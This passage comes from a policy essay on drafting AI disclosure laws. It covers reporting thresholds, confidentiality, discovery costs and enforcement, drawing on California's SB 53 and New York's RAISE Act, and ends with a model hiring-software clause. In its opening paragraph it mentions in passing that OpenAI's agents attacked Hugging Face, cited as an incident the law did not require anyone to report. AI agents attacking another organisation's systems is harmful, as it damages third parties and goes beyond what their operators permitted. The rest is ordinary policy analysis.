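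The main drawback of a closed list is that it omits whatever its drafters failed to foresee. California's SB 53, for example, required no report when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow definition of a reportable event, because broad definitions in other fields have made useful reports hard to find, and then letting officials widen it as they learn from the reports.

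### Tiers that are hard to game

Exempting small companies protects them from fixed costs, but Utah's discovery tiers and the accounting rules for small public companies both show that people will adjust their numbers to fall on the cheaper or more useful side of a threshold.

The more a company's costs jump at the threshold, the more it is tempted to stay below it. Suppose a duty costs $30,000 a year and applies to companies with revenue above $1 million. A company that keeps 10 cents of each extra dollar as profit would need $300,000 of new revenue to cover that cost, so it would gain from growing past $1 million only if it expected to pass $1.3 million. If the duty arrived in three steps of $10,000, at $1 million, $1.5 million and $2 million, the company would need only $100,000 of new revenue to cover each step.

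Legislators can also make a threshold harder to avoid. Under California's SB 53, a developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, so a company can't avoid the $500 million threshold by moving its models into a subsidiary. The computing power counted for a model also includes later training, so a company can't train a model to just under the limit and finish afterwards.

A rule also fails if companies can quietly decide it doesn't apply to them. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit, but employers largely judge for themselves whether their tools count. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They called this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise choosing thresholds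 that outsiders can verify.

They also warn against relying on company size, since a small firm can build an influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. Training compute is a poor guide to how many people use a model or for what, so they suggest using it only as a first screen for companies that deserve a closer look. SB 53 combines compute with revenue, and from 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. The department must consider how easily companies can tell in advance whether the law covers them and how easily outsiders can check.

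Any exemption leaves some danger uncovered. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks that require another law.

### Who sees the full report

Bommasani and colleagues would decide who receives information by asking who can use it. They often favor publication, because journalists, academics and the public tend to notice harm from technology before officials do. They think developers can safely publish what their competitors already know and can send sensitive commercial details to the government. Details of a specific security flaw should go first to the people who can fix it.

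SB 53 divides information in roughly this way. Large developers publish their safety frameworks and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. They send the summaries every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Aviation's record supports a similar division.

Less evidence supports giving researchers deeper access. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms, but no comparable scheme covers AI developers' internal reports. Many companies' terms of service restrict even tests of public models, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks losing access or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbor for independent testing. Bommasani and colleagues support a safe harbor modelled on the protection some security researchers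 already have.

Layered access requires an agency with the staff to read what it receives. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyberattack reports will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger. There should be far fewer AI incident reports, but keeping them confidential won't help an agency learn from them if it can't read them.

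A separate safeguard is to protect the report but not the facts behind it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests but does not keep them out of lawsuits. An evidentiary rule would do so while leaving logs, messages and test results available, much as the law on medical errors protects a hospital's analysis but not the patient's chart.

The hospital evidence is modest, and the protection would burden injured people. They would have to reconstruct from raw logs what the company had already worked out, and might need an expensive expert. The protection should also not cover statements that were false when the company made them, or Cruise could have used it to shield its misleading crash report.

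A less burdensome safeguard is to let a company admit what it doesn't know. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces terms that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators and published when she signed New York's RAISE Act. One term lets a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident involving a model someone else has modified. That makes an early report less likely to contain a guess that an opponent can later call a lie.

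### Limits on follow-up demands

Once a company has made the required disclosure, an opponent who wants more should have to give specific grounds for the request. Courts already apply a version of this test, as the judge did before ordering a search for the Connecticut expert's prompts. Utah's four-page procedure for discovery disputes shows how to limit the cost of arguing over such requests.

This feature helps those who are best at hiding evidence. Lahav describes a 1984 meeting where DuPont executives discussed C8, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon. They knew that C8 accumulated in human blood and seeped into drinking water. The chemical company's legal and medical teams recommended ending its use, but the executives doubled it. About 3,500 people living near a plant in West Virginia were later diagnosed with diseases linked to C8.

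Secrecy made that decision profitable. Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales estimated that in 1984, DuPont could expect to gain $1.1 billion by continuing to make the chemical and to lose about $100 million in fines and damages, largely because the lawsuits would come so late. In 1985, a neighbor with a sick child had no specific facts to put in a four-page complaint. The evidence requirement should therefore apply to private requesters but not to the regulator, who needs the power to inspect companies at random.

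Sharing the cost of extra demands works even if nobody can prove a bad motive. Recall the clinic that could threaten a developer with a $60,000 search over a claim worth $2,000 on average, and expect $29,500 from an evenly split settlement. If the clinic had to pay half of the search, its costs would rise from $5,000 to $35,000 and the developer's would fall to $30,000. The even split would become

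$2,000 + ($30,000 − $35,000)/2 = −$500

and the threat would be worthless. A patient with a claim worth $50,000 on average, who would lose money if she had to pay for the whole search, could still sue and expect to keep $15,000.

But having to pay for half of a $150,000 search would stop her, so a judge would need the power to excuse people who can't pay. Someone would also have to check the bill, since a company that can pass on its costs may inflate them.

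A judge could in principle do better than a fixed share. *Can Simple Mechanism Design Results be Used to Implement the Proportionality Standard* (Gelbach, 2015) showed mathematically that a well-informed judge could design payments that lead both sides to reveal honestly what a search is worth to them. The search would then happen only if its value to the requester exceeded the responder's costs plus the damage to the responder's case.

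Gelbach concluded that the judge would need an "enormous" amount of information, such as how likely each side is to hold each possible belief about the evidence. Auctioning the right to the search requires less information but could shift a lot of money from one side to the other. A judge could instead announce a price and let both sides accept or refuse it, but might choose the wrong price. A half share is cruder than any of these, though judges could apply it.

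Some searches are too expensive for one claim but still worth doing. Gelbach imagines 100 people suing the same company for $100,000 each, where a $1 million search would make the right result much more likely in every case. A judge hearing only one of those lawsuits might refuse the search. If the records one patient requests would show whether a diagnostic tool had failed thousands of others, the judge should have the power to waive the patient's share of the search cost.

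### Who enforces the rule

Leaving enforcement to officials prevents lawyers from sending notices in bulk, as they do under Proposition 65, but the mandate then works only if officials enforce it. Shen and colleagues say legislators should name one responsible agency, fund it adequately, and set penalties that fit the scale of the violation. AB 2013 names no enforcer. Shen and colleagues also warn that policing disclosures can draw staff away from worse misconduct. For example, an inspector reviewing a badly formatted training-data summary has less time to investigate a model that leaks medical records.

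If legislators allow private suits, requiring plaintiffs to show harm and giving defendants a chance to fix the fault would remove most of the profit from trivial claims. But few restaurants used California's $500 settlement for missing alcohol warning signs, which suggests that small businesses need enough time to fix the fault and a form they can easily understand.

Balanced fees, which let a court make either side pay the other's legal fees, have weaker support. Gelbach notes that in many civil rights and employment cases, Congress made losing defendants, but usually not losing plaintiffs, pay the other side's lawyers because it wanted private people to enforce those laws. A worker who might have to pay a large company's lawyers may never sue. Under SB 53, a whistleblower who wins a retaliation suit can recover legal fees, but one who loses doesn't automatically owe the developer's. This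 exception is reasonable because each suit requires an employee with a retaliation claim, so lawyers can't generate them in bulk.

### Lahav's log of every request

Because courts don't track most discovery requests, Lahav proposes that lawyers file every request and response electronically under a standard label. For the initial disclosures, they would file only a list of what they had handed over. They would also record how long they questioned each witness.

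Lawyers already write nearly all of these papers for each other, so Lahav expects the only new work to be writing a letter about each witness examination, which should take five to ten minutes. Lawyers could ask the judge to seal anything confidential. Researchers would need free access to the courts' electronic records. Lahav suggests trying the idea in a few districts first.

With such a log, researchers could count how many requests precede each motion to compel, compare large companies with individuals, and see how often lawyers use boilerplate. Lahav also expects the log to restrain the most abusive lawyers, who would know that a judge might read their demands. Most others would probably behave as before. Some might negotiate by letter or phone and file a formal request only after settling their disagreements, which would keep the worst demands out of the log.

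An agency could keep the same kind of record for an AI mandate, with two additions to Lahav's model order: the hours the responder spent and what the requester did with the answer. These would help identify demands that took many hours to answer and whose answers nobody used. Even with a complete log, an agency could not tell whether there are too many demands, because that depends partly on how much a society values the truth that some of them uncover. Lahav also notes that the benefits of a search are hard to estimate until it is over, while the costs are easier to predict.

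A log is useful only if someone has to act on it, which is the reason for an expiry date. SB 53 requires a yearly review of which companies the law covers, but not of whether its reports do any good. Legislators could learn more by randomly choosing half of the covered companies to start a year early. They should also be wary of small trials, since the larger follow-up by Cantone and Lee undercut the promising first results of the employment protocols.

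### Where the features conflict

Confidentiality encourages companies to admit failures, but it also stops the public from checking what officials do about them. The hidden reports about surgical staplers show how harmful that can be. If a rule copied aviation's division between accidents and near misses, companies would have a reason to classify injuries as near misses, so the agency would have to check their classifications.

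Keeping incident reports secret also undermines the requirement to show evidence before demanding more information, because outsiders who can't read the reports will rarely have specific facts to cite. If legislators adopt both features, the regulator or approved researchers must be able to ask questions without evidence, since few outsiders will be able to ask them.

Letting companies fix violations after a complaint weakens their incentive to comply beforehand, because a company that can correct a missing notice for free may wait until someone complains. Limiting this option to a company's first violation, and to violations that hurt nobody, would preserve most of the protection against trivial suits.

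The two sides in these arguments usually want different features. Transparency advocates object most to secret reports, short lists and enforcement that depends on one official. During the debate over AB 2013, the California Labor Federation wanted workers to know what data developers had used to train the systems that might hire or evaluate them, which a high-level summary doesn't include.

Regulated companies object to open-ended duties and to publishing anything a competitor could use. Some of AB 2013's opponents wanted it to cover only high-risk AI, and xAI called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its lawsuit. Companies also dislike filing similar reports in several places. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead, if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter.

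Bommasani and colleagues think disclosure conflicts less with security and competitiveness than it seems to. They argue that disclosure norms in AI are so undeveloped that companies could reveal considerably more before harming either. Much of the information already exists inside the company, so publishing it costs little. This last argument is more persuasive for large developers than for start-ups, which may not have documented the information yet.

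In New York's negotiations over the RAISE Act, Governor Hochul proposed requiring companies to report an incident within 15 days, and only if it had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators won a 72-hour deadline that starts when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and in return they accepted a law that mostly copies California's. The result is a short deadline for a narrow set of events, which probably limits defensive filing better than a short deadline for a broad set.

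### A badly drafted clause and a better one

Suppose a state wants rejected job applicants to know when software screened them out, so that they can correct its mistakes. Its legislators write:

> An employer that uses artificial intelligence in hiring must disclose that use, including but not limited to the systems, data, prompts and methods involved, and must provide further information on request. Any person may sue and recover $5,000 per violation plus attorneys' fees.

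A lawyer looking for quick settlements searches the job pages of 300 small employers for missing notices. One employer is a bakery chain whose manager asked a chatbot to polish a job advertisement. No software screened anyone, but the chain did use AI in hiring. If 80 people applied and each counts as a violation, the bakery faces a claim for $400,000, so it pays $7,000 to settle. The lawyer never needed to find a rejected applicant. If half of the 300 employers pay the same amount, the settlements total just over $1 million.

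A large staffing agency uses the clause against a smaller competitor. Since nothing limits who may ask or how often, it requests the competitor's prompts and methods every month. Each request takes ten minutes to write and 40 hours to answer. At $100 an hour, the competitor spends $48,000 a year on answers that give away the methods that win it clients.

A national retailer uses software to reject thousands of job applicants. It adds a sentence to every job advertisement saying that it may use AI at any stage of hiring, with a link to a 400-page inventory of its computer systems. A woman rejected because the software misread her employment dates learns nothing from the sentence or the inventory. The retailer is evading the mandate rather than weaponizing it, but the mandate's loose wording makes both possible.

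A redraft that uses all nine features could read:

> Before an employer rejects an applicant because of a software score, a person must check the facts behind the score against the application. The employer must tell the applicant that software scored the application, which facts lowered the score, and how to correct them. This section requires no other notice to applicants. An employer that received more than 5,000 applications last year, including those to its affiliates and to agencies that hire for it, must also test the software yearly for errors and unequal results. The employer must send the full test to the labor department, which must publish a summary and may give approved researchers access to the rest. Anyone who wants more information must state, in no more than four pages, specific facts that suggest a breach. The employer has five days to reply, and the department must decide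 within 14 days. The department may demand records at any time. A requester other than the rejected applicant must pay half the reasonable cost of the answer, unless the department waives the charge because the requester cannot afford it or the answer would benefit the public. The attorney general may sue over any breach. An applicant who lost a job or pay because of a breach may sue if the employer did not correct it within 30 days of notice. The court may award fees to either side in proportion to its success. No party may use the yearly test as evidence in a private suit against the employer, unless the employer knowingly falsified it, but the applications, scores and other records behind it remain open to discovery. The department must log each request, the hours it took to answer and its result. This section expires after five years unless the legislature renews it.

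The bakery now has no duty, because no software scored its applicants. The lawyer would need a client who had lost a job or pay, and an employer that had refused to remedy the loss. The staffing agency would have to state facts that suggest a breach and pay half the cost of each answer. The retailer must tell the rejected woman which dates its software used, and she can correct them.

The redraft is also eight times as complicated, and the department will need staff to administer it. An employer that ignores the law altogether may never be caught, as in New York City, because a rejected applicant can't tell whether software was involved. Only random inspections would catch such an employer.

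The redraft also cannot ensure that a human reviewer actually considers each rejection. A reviewer who has to approve 400 rejections in a morning will click through them, and each will count as checked. The staffing agency could also avoid the charge by paying a rejected applicant to make its requests, although it would still need facts to support them.

An older applicant who suspects age bias would lose one source of evidence, because she couldn't use the retailer's own test in her lawsuit even if it showed that the software favored younger people. Her lawyer would have to hire someone to repeat the analysis from the raw scores, which might cost more than the pay she lost. If the attorney general had read the test and done nothing, the applicant might never learn that it existed.
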